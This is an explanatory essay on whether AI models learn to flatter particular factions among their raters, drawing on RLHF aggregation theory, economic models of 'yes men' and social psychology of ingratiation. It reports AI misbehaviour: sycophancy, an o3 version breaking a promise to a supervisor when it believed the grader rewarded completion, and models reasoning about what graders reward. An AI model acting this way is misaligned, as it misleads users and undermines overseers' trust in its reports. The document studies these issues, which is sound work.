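# Measuring whether AI systems ingratiate themselves with factions among their evaluators

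## What it means for an AI system to take sides among its evaluators

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn much of their manner from the people and programs that judge their answers. Those evaluators often disagree. A conservative and a liberal may want different things from an answer about gun control, and a physician may object to advice that a patient finds clear. A model might deal with such disagreement through selective ingratiation, in which it pleases one group of evaluators with concessions that neither the facts nor the task justify. Other groups either don't receive these concessions or are made worse off by them. Selective ingratiation is narrower than sycophancy, the better-studied tendency of models to agree with or flatter a person more than the facts and the task warrant.

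### How evaluators shape a model

A developer starts with a model trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters see a question with two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer. One of the paper's examples is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", but the rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

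Many such choices make up the preference data, and from them the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives a score r(x, y) to any answer y to a question x. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, ties the scores to the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%. In the last step, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The score depends only on the question and the answer, not on who did the choosing, so the formula treats raters as if they all shared one scale of quality.

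An evaluator, in the relevant sense, is anyone or anything whose judgment affects a model's training, release or ranking. This includes paid raters as well as graders, the automated processes that score a model's output. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process that combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. Before a launch, the company also runs automated tests, has in-house experts spend time with the model, checks its safety, and gives the new version to a small share of users to see how they react.

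### Where evaluators divide

Evaluators form a faction when they share a standpoint and disagree with other evaluators about which answers deserve approval. Politics is the plainest example. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, without telling them which model wrote each answer or how the researchers had prompted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers that argued the conservative side averaged 0.74 among people on that side of the issue and 0.48 among their opponents. Answers that argued the liberal side averaged 0.75 among people on that side and 0.47 among their opponents. Answers with a paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 and 0.69 among the two groups. On some issues, including the other side's case lowered approval considerably. Conservatives' approval on abortion, for example, fell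 by 26% when the answer went from one-sided to balanced.

Expertise divides evaluators too, though the evidence is thinner. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the same chatbot answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. Laypeople rated the answers favourably throughout, and they tended to find the ChatGPT answers that physicians scored as more accurate harder to understand. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence. A study in urban India, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), found a clearer split. Given two chatbot designs, participants with more education chose the one named Verity 64% of the time, while those with less education chose it 28% of the time.

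Disagreement alone does not make a faction, because careless raters also disagree. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and AI judges on 200 supportive conversations between people. The AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and the crowdworkers were much less reliable. The crowdworkers may have held a different view of empathy, or they may only have read the instructions less closely. Calling them a faction would require evidence that they agreed among themselves.

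Users and safety testers can want opposite things from the same reply. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched conversation logs for near-identical risky prompts that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, largely because models choose their words with some randomness. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made users less likely to write again, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites a study by Pasch of some 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. In those votes, refusals on ethical grounds cut a model's share of wins from 36% to 8%. Neither study included safety testers' views of the same replies, so they document only the users' side of the conflict. OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model covers both sides. Users in the trial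 liked the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it, then began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout because it had found the model too eager to please.

### How far experts agree on sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain, and nearly all the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, de Mello and colleagues, 2026) include that motive. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive and use the word for a pattern in a model's output. Some definitions don't require a factual error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), for example, counts any affirmation of a user that displaces independent judgment or appropriate correction. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) objects that the word describes behaviour intended to win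 human approval, but none of the tests it reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. It proposes more modest terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that don't measure human perception.

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and then asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Most of the respondents were academics, and about two thirds worked in the United States. Among them, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and 88.7% agreed that RLHF or similar training on preferences is its primary cause. They disagreed much more about what sycophancy consists of, as the spread of scores for single behaviours indicates.

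| Behaviour | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back | +2.13 | 1.35 |
| Presents information selectively to support the user's stated opinion | +1.75 | 1.33 |
| Gives the user unwarranted praise | +1.74 | 1.35 |
| Shifts to match the user's stance on interpersonal conflicts | +1.34 | 1.26 |
| Omits feedback that could hurt the user's feelings | +0.39 | 1.67 |
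| Uses language that conveys deference to the user | +0.21 | 1.41 |
| Mirrors the user's communication style | −0.27 | 1.17 |
| Gives simpler answers to users who appear less educated | −0.56 | 1.39 |

The survey's reliability for a single expert was 0.184, meaning that roughly less than a fifth of the variation in individual scores came from the behaviours themselves. The rest came from differences between raters and from chance. The reliability of the average across all 106 experts was 0.960, but this is mostly the effect of averaging, since the standard formula gives 0.96 for 106 raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.184. A similar panel would rank the behaviours in nearly the same order, even though two experts picked at random might well disagree about any one of them. Pooling raters in a reward model can hide their disagreement in much the same way. Some of the variation probably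 comes from the questionnaire. Scores varied most for desirable conduct, such as correcting a user's errors, and five respondents said they were unsure what the negative end of the scale meant.

When a behaviour concerned the user's opinions or claims, experts called it sycophantic whether the model agreed openly or only selected evidence that supported them. When it concerned the user as a person, they called open flattery sycophantic but were close to neutral about a softer tone or a withheld criticism. A model that favoured one faction only through warmth and tact would therefore be showing the kind of behaviour experts agree about least. The survey also described one user at a time, except in the item on less educated users, which compares the treatment of one group with that of another. The results therefore help define an unwarranted concession but provide little information about who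 receives it.

### Four conditions, and some hard cases

Selective ingratiation adds that comparison. It requires all of the following:

- The answer changes with the faction that is judging, or that the available cues suggest is judging.
- The change raises that faction's approval.
- Neither accuracy nor legitimate instructions warrant the change.
- Other factions do not get an equal concession, or the concession comes at their expense.

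A ten-year-old who asks why the sky is blue should get a simpler answer than a physics student. Each audience prefers the answer adapted to it, but the task also warrants the adaptation, and the experts' mean of −0.56 for simpler answers to less educated users is consistent with this. That justification no longer holds when the content changes along with the vocabulary. Several participants in the Indian study felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value. A chatbot would be ingratiating itself with people of that opinion if it recommended a needless drug to them and to nobody else.

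A fixed political slant fails the first condition because it does not change with the evaluator. GPT's default answers in the study by Stray and colleagues averaged 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives. One may fairly object to that slant, but the model wrote the answers with no information about who would read them.

A model that flatters everyone equally is sycophantic but does not take sides. For example, a model that calls every essay brilliant meets neither the first condition nor the last. A model that gives each side the one-sided answer it likes is harder to classify. On the figures above, conservatives' approval would rise from 0.68 for the balanced answer to 0.74, and liberals' from 0.69 to 0.75, a gain of 0.06 for each. This tailoring is unwarranted for a user who wanted an overview, but it is even-handed unless one side's answer harms the other, for example by misrepresenting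 its views. If the model gave conservatives the partisan answer and liberals the balanced one, it would meet all four conditions.

A model that is following legitimate instructions can appear to favour one group. For example, a hospital may instruct its chatbot to give clinicians exact drug doses but refer patients to a pharmacist. Clinicians get more information and are pleased, while patients get less, but the hospital is entitled to set that rule. Influence over a model does not by itself confer that right. A grader has enormous influence over training, but its job is to represent what the developer wants, so a model that satisfies the grader against the developer's known wishes is not obeying anyone entitled to decide. A developer's authority to set rules also gives a model no reason to overpraise the developer's work.

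A developer might deliberately make a model loyal, say to the developer's own products or to a government. Having a rival group do the judging can distinguish this from ingratiation, because a loyal model will keep serving its patron while an ingratiating one will switch to the rival. A loyalty that appears only when the patron's own people are judging is harder to classify. If the model is following an open rule about who gets which service, the developer's instructions justify the difference. But instructions cannot make a false statement accurate, so following a secret order to tell the patron's people welcome falsehoods would still meet the definition, and the developer, not the raters, would be at fault.

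### Three explanations that need different evidence

If an audit finds that a model's answers suit one faction better than another, the reason may be that training favoured the majority. When most raters share a taste, a reward model fitted to the pooled choices will tend to reflect it, and the finished model will give everyone the majority's answer. Establishing this requires knowing who the raters were and how each faction rates the model's ordinary answers. If this explanation is right, telling the model who is asking should not change its answers. The result is then strictly a fixed slant rather than selective ingratiation, even though a different pool of raters would have produced a different slant.

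Or the model may have learned to respond to cues. The reward formula has no variable for the rater, but a question can carry information about the person who wrote it, and in some datasets that person is also the judge. In PRISM, the source of the South African example, participants wrote their own prompts. If people who phrase a question in progressive terms also tend to reward progressive answers, a reward model can learn the association, and training will then push the main model to match its answers to the phrasing. Showing this requires experiments that hold the question constant and vary only the cue. Ye and colleagues list such "identity cue" tests among the existing ways of measuring sycophancy.

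Neither of these explanations requires intent. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason for the score, and a model can learn the link between a cue and a successful answer without representing approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. The classifier relied on that cue without trying to please anyone. The social psychologist Edward E. Jones included strategy in his definition of ingratiation among people, but applied to a model, the word describes what its answers do without assuming a motive.

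The remaining explanation is that the model reasons about whom to please. Testing it requires evidence of what the model believes about its judges. Written reasoning helps when it exists. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. But a model may act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, so Højmark and colleagues, from the AI safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the beliefs directly by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

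A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that the late version's conduct depended on what it believed the grader wanted, and that this dependence grew during training. The evidence applies only partly to factions, because the conflict was between a grader and a company's leadership rather than between groups of human raters, and because the versions tested had received no safety training. The researchers used documents because stating a preference in the prompt can reveal that it is a test. In some trials with stated preferences, models thought the grader's preference was a trap and chose the other side, and one reasoned that it should side with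 users because graders would reward that.

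## When approval from divided evaluators rewards taking sides

A simple calculation shows when training would reward a model for taking sides. Suppose 60% of raters belong to faction A and 40% to faction B, and the model can answer a contested question by arguing A's side, arguing B's side, or giving a balanced account. Each faction rates an answer for its own side 2, a balanced answer 1.5, and an answer for the other side 0.

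| Answer | Value to A | Value to B | Average over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's side | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Balanced | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B's side | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

Without any information about the rater, the model earns the most reward by giving the balanced answer. If a cue always revealed the rater's faction, the model would earn a reward of 2 every time by taking that faction's side.

Most cues fall somewhere in between. Let p be the probability that the rater belongs to the faction an answer favours, and let v be the value of the balanced answer. The one-sided answer earns 2p on average and the balanced answer earns v, so taking a side pays when

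p > v / 2

In the example the threshold is 0.75, and A's 60% share of the raters is below it. If both factions valued balance at only 1, the threshold would drop to 0.5. Siding with A would then earn 1.2, compared with 1 for balance, and training would favour the majority even without a cue.

Real approval ratings give a similar threshold. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, a one-sided political answer scored about 0.06 higher in approval than a balanced one among people on its side and about 0.21 lower among their opponents. Taking a side would therefore raise average approval only if the chance that a rater was on that side exceeded 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.06), or about 78%. That threshold is based on averages over 20 issues. The threshold for siding with conservatives is probably lower on abortion, where they preferred an answer on their side to a balanced one by a much wider margin.

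An imperfect cue can favour the larger faction. Suppose that the wording of a question points to the rater's true faction 75% of the time. When it points to A, the rater belongs to A with a probability of 82%, because A is the larger faction, and siding with A earns 1.64 on average. When it points to B, the probability that the rater belongs to B is only 67%, and balance still earns more. A model that maximises reward will therefore side with A when people sound like A and give a balanced answer when they sound like B. The average value to A's raters rises from 1.5 to 1.875, while the average for B's raters falls to 1.125, since a quarter of them sound like A and receive an answer they value at 0. If nothing in the task warrants the difference, this is selective ingratiation. In this example, it occurs when the cue is right between about 67% and 82% of the time. Above that range the model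 tailors its answers to both factions, and below it the model gives everyone a balanced answer. A good enough cue makes it rewarding to please even a tiny faction. Researchers have tested this possibility by training models on a small exploitable minority of users.

### What a reward model learns from pooled choices

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater's odds of picking one answer over another are e^d, where d is how much more the rater values the first. A member of A values an answer that takes A's side half a point more than a balanced answer, so the odds of picking it are e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%. A member of B values it 1.5 points less than the balanced answer and picks it 18% of the time. The answer that takes A's side therefore beats the balanced one in 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 18%, or about 45%, of the pooled comparisons.

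The reward model is trained only on the raters' pooled choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the other candidates.

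Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If r(y) is the score of answer y and σ is the Bradley–Terry function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, the best-fitting scores satisfy

Borda(y) = average over candidates z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The win rate that the scores predict for each answer must match its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

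The theorem gives a reassuring result in the example if raters choose with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model. But in their own analysis, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell assume that each rater always picks the answer he or she values more, and this changes the winner. Each percentage below is the average of an answer's win rates against the other two.

| Answer | Choices with Bradley–Terry randomness | Perfectly consistent choices |
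|---|---|---|
| A's side | 51% | 60% |
| Balanced | 60% | 50% |
| B's side | 39% | 40% |

When raters choose with some randomness, how often they pick an option partly reflects how strongly they feel about it. B's raters intensely dislike A's side and pick it over balance 18% of the time, while A's raters mildly prefer their own side and pick balance 38% of the time. If every rater always picked the option they preferred, a mild preference would count as much as an intense one, and the majority would win. Real raters presumably fall between these two cases. Multiplying every value in the example by four makes choices more consistent and puts A's side narrowly ahead, though the order of the averages stays the same.

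Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give answers that mention the grants lower scores, which slightly improves the chatbot's answers for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

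They also tested real preference data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The researchers gave reward models pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness choices preferred the harmful reply 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness choices and 25.1% for one trained on both. The raters disagreed because they had different instructions, so the result shows the effect of pooling their choices but doesn't involve factions with views of their own.

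The outcome also depends on which answers are compared. Suppose someone adds a clumsy version of B's side, which A's raters like least and B's raters rank between balance and A's side. If raters are consistent, A's side still wins 60% of its comparisons, but balance now wins 67% because everybody prefers it to the clumsy answer. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the Borda count to favour broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower, stronger support. A's raters could put their own side back in first place by pretending to prefer the clumsy answer to the balanced one. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward such misreporting.

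Many developers reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a single majority verdict before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. If the raters are consistent, A's side wins all of its votes, and adding the clumsy answer no longer helps balance. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model directly on the raters' choices, still combines their preferences without any theory of whose should count. Other aggregation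 rules would create different incentives.

### What changes when the prompt carries a cue

If a prompt's wording reveals the rater's faction, that context is no longer hidden, and the scores can differ between A's prompts and B's. If the wording identifies the faction perfectly, all the choices recorded for A's prompts come from A's raters, and the fitted scores for those prompts put an answer that takes A's side half a point above a balanced one.

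Further training can turn that small lead into a large change in behaviour. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(βg), where g is the gap between their scores and β is the strength of the optimisation. If the odds start even and the gap is half a point, the model gives the answer that takes A's side rather than the balanced one 62% of the time when β is 1, 92% when β is 5 and over 99% when β is 10.

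Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied this process for users with false beliefs. They point out that if raters prefer replies that confirm a user's stance, training can reward agreement on both sides of an issue, even when the data cover the two sides evenly. To test for this, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

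They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and less common where they favoured correction. This is good evidence that reward models respond to what a user appears to believe and that optimisation strengthens this effect. The experiment didn't compare the treatment of different factions.

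### Why subordinates report what the boss believes

Workers have a similar incentive when their pay depends on a supervisor's subjective evaluation. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that this gives them reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss needs to estimate a quantity X, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can produce an estimate, S, that gets more accurate the harder they work. The boss has a rougher estimate, B. Nobody will ever learn X, so the boss can't pay for accuracy and instead pays more the closer the employee's report is to B.

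This gives the employee a reason to work, because S and B both scatter around X and a more accurate S will usually be closer to B. But the employee may also pick up hints about what the boss thinks. Suppose the employee's estimate is 100 and a hint suggests the boss believes 110. Let the errors be independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for the employee's estimate, 4 for the boss's and 1 for the hint. An employee trying to get X right would give the hint one sixth of the weight and report about 101.7, while one trying to match the boss would give it five sixths and report about 108.3. If the hint were perfect, an employee trying to match the boss would repeat the boss's number and gain nothing from working on the problem.

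Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that optimally designed contracts can secure both effort and truthful reports, so the distortion depends on how the firm uses the boss's opinion. Prendergast's model also fits some offices poorly. The post on Overcoming Bias observes that a boss in this position should hide his or her opinion, yet real bosses with yes-men tend to announce theirs. One explanation it offers is that these bosses have superiors who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them.

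Conformity can also arise when nobody rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) describes a company whose model is less reliable in a user's field than advertised. A more reliable model relies more on its evidence and less on what people already believed, so its answers tend to be bolder. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating to imitate this boldness. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, it does best by making some answers sycophantic, because checks tend to expose the weaker model's larger errors and users check expected answers less. The analysis covers only one user, but two factions with opposite expectations would presumably check opposite answers. A company whose model could tell them apart would then have a reason to slant its answers towards what each faction expects.

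### One agent with two audiences

Bar-Isaac and Deb (2013), in *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, analysed an agent who depends on two audiences with opposed preferences. In one of their examples, a manager reports to a finance director and a marketing director and completes two projects each period. Each project can suit finance, suit marketing or be a compromise. A manager talented at finance does finance projects at no cost, compromises at cost c, and marketing projects at a cost C that is at least as high as c. For a manager talented at marketing, the costs of finance and marketing projects are swapped. Each director values a project that suits their own department at 1, a compromise at m (between 0 and 1) and a project that suits the other department at 0. Both directors care about both projects, and what they pay depends on what they expect the manager to do.

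If both directors see both projects, the manager can't please one without alienating the other. A lasting compromise is then possible, provided that

c ≤ δ(2m − 1)

where δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the manager values the next period relative to the present one. Since compromising has a cost, the condition requires m to be more than one half, so a compromise has to be worth more than the average of the two extremes. The balanced answer in the 60/40 example passes this test when its value is 1.5, because the average of the extremes is 1.

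If each director sees only one of the projects, the compromise breaks down. A finance type could do a pure finance project for the finance director, earn that director's full confidence at no cost and lose nothing with the marketing director, who wouldn't see it. A compromise would then identify the manager as a marketing type, so marketing types would have no reason to bear its cost either. Catering to both sides can last if C is no greater than δ, with managers doing a finance project for the finance director and a marketing project for the marketing director. Bar-Isaac and Deb proved that this is impossible when both directors see everything. Their main results assume that managers don't randomise, but even if they do, compromise under separate observation can last for only a finite number of periods.

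Catering to both directors makes the manager worse off, because each director guesses that the other is getting the opposite treatment and so pays less. With m = 0.75, c = 0.2, C = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the manager earns 2.6 per period from compromise, 2 from doing the work that comes naturally, and 1.5 from catering to both directors. Under separate observation, though, doing what comes naturally is stable only if C is at least 18, because below that the manager would be tempted to impress both directors. In the published version, Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014) reach the same overall conclusion, that concern for reputation helps the agent when the audiences observe together and hurts when they observe separately. In a companion paper, *What is a good reputation?* (2014), they add that the agent's return from reputation need not rise steadily, so a better reputation with one audience isn't always an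 advantage.

### Which assumptions carry over to model training

Raters usually work under something close to separate observation, because they see the answers to their own prompt and rarely see what the model wrote for people with other views. The model therefore still has an incentive to cater to each faction, but mostly without the penalty. In Bar-Isaac and Deb's theory, directors suspect that the manager is two-faced and pay less, whereas a rater comparing two answers has no reason to mark one down for what the model may have told somebody else. The theory fits better once a company sells the model, because the company then has a reputation to protect and its customers can compare answers.

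Prendergast's assumption that nobody learns the truth fits political questions and partly fits technical advice that lay raters can't judge. It doesn't fit mathematics with a proof checker or code with good tests. If training in these settings still rewards agreement over correctness, Shapira and colleagues attribute the problem to a badly specified check.

Workers' dislike of effort has no obvious counterpart in AI models. Developers still face a version of the employer's problem, because on many questions their only measure of quality is someone's opinion. Prendergast's remedy of weaker incentives roughly corresponds to a lower β, which would reduce both the distortion and any real improvement from the raters' choices.

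The manager and the employee also plan ahead, which a model in training need not do. In Cheng and Reshidi's account, the company does the planning by setting the reporting policy before any question arrives. This describes training reasonably well, but they also assume that the user knows the policy, and few users know how a developer trained its model. The Borda theorem is idealised too, because it assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models have to score answers they have never seen. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that a reward model with a restricted form can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

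The 60/40 example depends most on the assumption that a cue in the prompt is evidence of the judge's faction. If one person writes the prompt and an unrelated person rates the answers, the wording reveals the writer's faction but is little evidence of the rater's. Raters may still reward agreement with the writer's view out of courtesy, but they are rewarding agreement with their own only if they happen to share it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, though they haven't tested this. Users do both when they rate a chatbot's replies in their own conversations.

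## How people flatter some judges and not others

When a subordinate praises a manager, the manager and any colleagues who overhear often wonder why, but a rater comparing two chatbot answers has little reason to ask why one is so agreeable. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have studied how flatterers deal with suspicion and with judges who disagree, and how bystanders react to flattery. They studied only people, but their findings suggest what to look for in a model that favours some of its evaluators.

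### Jones's theory of ingratiation

Edward E. Jones gave the standard account of ingratiation in a 1964 book, defining it as strategic behaviour "illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" in their opinion of one's personal qualities. By "illicitly" he meant that the ingratiator exploits the unspoken rules of ordinary conversation, in which people take a compliment as an honest opinion. Whether an act is ingratiation can therefore depend on its motive. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Roos Vonk gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation only if the helper hopes for something in return, such as borrowing the friend's car.

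Jones described four main tactics:

- Praise exaggerates a person's good qualities and leaves out the bad ones. Jones thought it worked best on qualities that people doubted in themselves, and that flatterers could make it more believable by first mentioning a weakness the person already knew about.
- Agreement ranges from endorsing an opinion to copying someone's behaviour. It is especially welcome when the flatterer seems to have changed their mind, and when the other person wants to believe something but isn't sure of it.
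- Favours make people grateful and leave them feeling that they owe something.
- Self-presentation means describing oneself in the way the judge would like. This can involve boasting, but also modesty or the admission of a weakness, which implies trust.

He also named three things that make ingratiation more likely: the value of what the judge can give, the chance that flattery will succeed, and how legitimate it seems to the person doing it. The value of the reward matters only if flattery has some chance of winning it. A student gains nothing by flattering a machine that marks multiple-choice tests, however much the mark matters, but might gain something by flattering an examiner who grades essays by general impression. How legitimate flattery seems depends on the situation, so someone who would be ashamed to flatter a friend for money may consider it part of the job when selling cars.

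In training, the stake corresponds fairly closely to how much an evaluator's approval counts towards the reward, and the odds to how easily an agreeable answer wins that approval. Nothing in the reward itself corresponds to a sense of legitimacy, so a developer has to add something that does, such as a penalty for flattery.

Rank affects what is at stake, because people of high rank usually control more of what others want. In an experiment that Jones published with Kenneth Gergen and Robert Jones in 1963, first-year and senior students in a naval officer-training programme exchanged written opinions with a partner of the other rank. The researchers stressed getting along to some students and accuracy to others. First-year students moved their stated opinions towards their partner's more than seniors did. The researchers could choose the instructions but not the students' rank, and a senior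 would normally know more about the navy, so some of this deference may have been reasonable.

Jones's best-known idea is the ingratiator's dilemma. The more someone depends on a judge, the more they could gain from flattery, but the more reason the judge has to doubt it. Suppose that half of all reports are good, that honest readers praise only the good ones, and that flatterers praise everything. If 20% of readers are flatterers, a report that receives praise is good with a probability of

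0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%

Readers have the most to gain from praising a report when its author decides their pay. If 80% of them are flatterers, the probability that a praised report is good falls to 56%, barely above the 50% for a report that nobody has read.

Flatterers can make their praise look less automatic. Jones recommended disagreeing about trivial things and agreeing where the other person wants support. For example, a reader who criticizes the font but praises the argument is harder to tell from an honest one. Judges may also enjoy flattery even when they see through it, because being courted is a sign of their importance. Westphal and Stern (2006) cite Jones's paraphrase of Emerson on this point in *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*. Vonk adds that the targets of flattery are usually less suspicious than observers, and that flatterers may not notice their own insincerity.

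### How well flattery works

Flattery makes people more likeable without making them seem more competent, according to an experiment by Godfrey, Jones and Lord (1986). Fifty pairs of Princeton students who did not know each other had two 20-minute conversations, a week apart. Before the second, the researchers told one student in each pair either to make the other like them or to appear extremely competent. Those who tried to be liked raised their average likeability rating from 6.55 to 7.35 on a ten-point scale, while their competence rating stayed almost the same (from 5.85 to 5.80). Those who tried to look competent gained 0.20 points for competence, too little to distinguish from chance, and lost 0.70 for likeability.

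Gordon (1996) found a similar pattern when he combined the existing research in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly stronger one on liking. The difference matters for AI because a rater who picks the better of two answers may be judging performance or expressing liking. If flattery affects raters as it does strangers in a laboratory, it should raise scores for friendliness more than scores for accuracy, and a single overall preference would combine the two.

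A forum post, *Political Skills which Increase Income*, reports Gordon's figures for each tactic, drawn from 69 studies. Each figure is a Cohen's d, the difference between the average rating with the tactic and the average without it, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The table's last column converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen rating with the tactic is higher than one without it, assuming that ratings in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

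| Tactic | Cohen's d | Chance of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.31 | 59% |
| Agreement | 0.23 | 56% |
| Self-presentation, all kinds | 0.15 | 54% |
| Favours | 0.05 | 51% |
| Modesty (a kind of self-presentation) | 0.77 | 71% |
| Self-promotion (a kind of self-presentation) | −0.17 | 45% |

Apart from modesty, these are small advantages. They could still matter in training, where an algorithm can exploit a slight edge over a very large number of comparisons. Praise most clearly outperformed the other tactics when people directed it at superiors. Gordon also found that transparent ingratiation worked less well, as Jones's dilemma would suggest, but still had some effect.

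According to the post, the average effect was much larger in laboratories than outside them, where it was negative. In a reply to a reader, the post's author notes that the setting no longer predicted the effect once Gordon accounted for transparency. Colleagues who know someone well may be better at noticing a change in behaviour. Flattery can still work outside a laboratory when the relationship is short. In a study by the communication researcher John Seiter, waitresses at two restaurants in Utah complimented some customers on their choice of dish. Across 94 tables of two, tips averaged about 18.9% with the compliment and 16.4% without it. A rater who judges a few answers from an unnamed model is more like the diner than the colleague.

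### Two audiences that disagree

A flatterer needs to know what a judge likes and, when two judges disagree, whether they will tell each other what they heard. Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, studied the easier case, in which each audience gets its own message. They gave Columbia University students a short essay about a young man called James that contained good, bad and ambiguous descriptions of his behaviour. Each student then described James, without naming him, to two people who supposedly knew him. The students knew that one liked James and the other disliked him. Each recipient had to guess whom their message described.

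The researchers excluded 36 students who doubted the set-up, leaving 151. Two coders who did not know each student's condition rated the messages from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

| Order of writing | Average message to the person who liked James | Average message to the person who disliked James |
|---|---|---|
| To the person who liked him first | 1.62 | −0.97 |
| To the person who disliked him first | 1.74 | −0.41 |

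The students had all read the same essay, yet their two descriptions differed by more than 2 points on average, whichever they wrote first. This is clear evidence of tailoring but weaker evidence of ingratiation, because the students had nothing to gain from being liked, and describing James as the recipient saw him might have made him easier to recognise.

About ten minutes after the second message, the researchers told each student that one recipient had identified James and the other had not. They chose the successful recipient at random. Students then wrote down what they remembered of the essay. Their recollections averaged 0.66 when the person who liked James had supposedly succeeded and −0.01 when the person who disliked him had. Success with an audience therefore seems to have changed what the students remembered, not just what they were willing to say. When 109 of the students repeated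 the memory test a week later, the researchers found no effect.

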